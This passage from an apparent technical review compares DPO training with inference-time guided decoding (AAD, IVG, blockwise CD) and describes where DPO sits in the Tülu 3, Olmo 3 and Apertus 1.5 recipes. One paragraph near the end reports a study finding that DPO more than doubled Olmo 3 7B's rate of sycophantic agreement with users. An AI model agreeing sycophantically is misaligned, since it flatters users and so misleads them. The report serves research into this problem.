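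The better test uses OLMo 2, whose developers had already released DPO versions trained by adjusting all the weights on a large set of preferences. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred AAD to greedy DPO in 71.5% of comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter model and 75.2% with the 13-billion. AAD's lead over EFT was smaller, with win rates of 58.1% and 55.8%. AAD, EFT and best-of-2 used roughly equal computation, but KL was not held equal, so some of AAD's gain may come from moving further from the reference model.

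AAD roughly halves the speed of generation on one GPU, because every token needs a pass through both models. It reaches about three quarters of normal speed when the models run in parallel on two GPUs. How well AAD works depends on how the model was trained. With PPO models, it helped on two datasets but failed on Skywork, where it scored 3.02 against 10.4 for best-of-2.

A developer can avoid the slower generation by training on AAD's output. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again, using AAD answers as the preferred responses and ordinary samples from the DPO model as the rejected ones. Starting from 10% of the preference data, this method nearly matched training on all of it. In repeat trials on UltraFeedback and Argilla, the first round helped, but a second round made the model worse.

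### Integrated Value Guidance

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses two signals from small models to steer a large one, whereas AAD uses one signal for one model. The first signal, the implicit value, is the log-ratio of a small model's probabilities after DPO to its probabilities before. The second, the explicit value, comes from a prefix scorer trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) adds the implicit value to the large model's log-probabilities at every token and uses the explicit value to choose between chunks of text. In the main set-up, it keeps two partial answers, samples two 30-token continuations of each, and keeps the best two of the four.

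The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The implicit value comes from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model before and after DPO:

| Steered model | Unsteered | Implicit value, per token | Best-of-4 | Explicit value, per chunk | IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9% | 16.1% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
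| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 19.6% | 22.1% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing between chunks. Token-level guidance had almost no effect on its own here, although it added as much as three points on top of chunk selection. With a second set of guides, trained on UltraFeedback, chunk selection alone beat IVG on both Mistral and Mixtral. Each win rate has a sampling error of 1 to 1.7 points, so many of the gaps between the last two columns are too small to interpret.

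When the signals' roles were swapped so that the explicit scorer guided Mistral token by token, the average score from a separate reward model fell from 2.05 to −8.01. The same swap changed the Llama models' scores little. Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue test had shown the same split in milder form.

This is useful independent evidence for blockwise CD, which most later comparisons left out. Selecting chunks by the explicit value is blockwise CD with an extra partial answer retained, and it beat best-of-4 with the same scorer for all four models and both sets of guides. (The paper gives the number of full samples as 4 in one place and 16 in another; 16 would make the result more impressive.) Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the steered models, to save computation, so the results don't show how either method compares with DPO on those models.

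They also timed the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and suggest that chunk selection alone may be more efficient, because it added little delay while token-level guidance needed two more model passes for every token. But they generated only one answer at a time, which leaves GPU capacity unused. Token-level guidance needs fewer operations, since two 7-billion-parameter passes add about 20% to the work for each token, while four candidate chunks roughly quadruple the large model's work. Token-level guidance could therefore be more efficient on a busy server.

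### Where DPO comes in the training of released models

Developers who publish their training recipes often use DPO as one stage among several. *Tülu 3* and *Olmo 3*, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, have the same three stages, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, DPO second, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) last. In RLVR, the reward comes from a check on the answer, such as running code against test cases. *Limite 1B* (2026) starts with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, then applies a short DPO stage before several rounds of reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family that Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, document, puts DPO after reinforcement learning:

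| Model | Order of the main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, reinforcement learning with short supervised stages |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, online DPO, a short self-distillation stage |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, offline DPO, online DPO |

These recipes add reinforcement learning but keep DPO. But *Olmo 3* (2025) observes that most recent work on open "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. Olmo 3's developers kept DPO because reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

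Olmo 3's developers also used DPO to improve reasoning rather than to learn what people like. The pairs for the thinking model contain no human choices. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Further supervised training on the stronger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the same kind of answers paired with bad ones made it better. The developers conclude that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

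Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage also omits the KL penalty. The developers call this common practice and report that it did not cause over-optimisation. This does not show that the penalty is unnecessary for chat, because a reward based on checking answers is harder to exploit than a preference score. But without the penalty, the trade-off between reward and KL, which most comparisons of DPO and CD use, no longer describes the whole training process.

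The Apertus report gives the most detail on online DPO at scale. The 8-billion-parameter model generates 12 answers to each prompt, and a 27-billion-parameter judge model scores their helpfulness. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues first trained that model on about 246,000 fixed preference pairs. The online stage for the larger model then used 144 computing nodes for just under 12 hours, including 16 that only ran the judge.

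Preference training raised the average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller Apertus model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger. The developers measured these results on their own development suite, which they also used to guide their choices, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Even so, a gain of more than five points is good evidence that DPO still helps after reinforcement learning.

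Apertus's settings are another example of why β is a poor guide to strength. Apertus used β = 25 for offline DPO and 0.1 for online DPO, but the offline version divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For a 250-token answer, a β of 25 therefore has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.1.

DPO can also add unwanted behaviour that later training does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on pairs made from a strong and a weak model produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The contrast between strong and weak models that helps reasoning may therefore also transfer other habits of the stronger model.

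### Preference tuning as a service, and decoding in products

Some customers can use DPO without access to a model's weights. For *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO interface, using 438 preference pairs per run, three epochs and β values from 0.05 to 2. This example covers one provider and one model, and providers change what they offer, but it weakens the argument that guided decoding is the only option for closed models.

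Training reports reveal much less about how a product generates its answers. A provider could sample several answers and return the best one, or apply a value function to every block, and the training recipe would look the same. Selection from several samples is documented in training. Apertus's online DPO, for example, uses the best of 12 samples as the preferred answer, and training on it moves some of the benefit of search into the weights. This is not evidence for or against token-level or value-guided decoding in a deployed product.

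The methods also differ in how hard they are to run on servers. A DPO model is just another set of weights, so existing software can run it without changes. Blockwise CD has to interrupt generation after every block, and tokenwise guidance has to keep a second model synchronised with the first for many users at once. For these reasons, a company could reasonably choose DPO even if a guided decoder gave slightly better answers.

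### What adoption can show

The published recipes show that DPO works in large training runs and can come before or after reinforcement learning, and some developers measured a gain from it. They don't show that DPO beats guided decoding, because measuring the gain from adding a DPO stage doesn't test guided decoding. The recipes also aren't independent evidence. Apertus's DPO prompts came from an Olmo 3 dataset, and many of Olmo 3's came from Tülu 3. Developers who inherit data and code for DPO have a strong reason to use it again, regardless of how well it works. All of these models are open, with published methods, and companies that keep their methods secret may choose differently.
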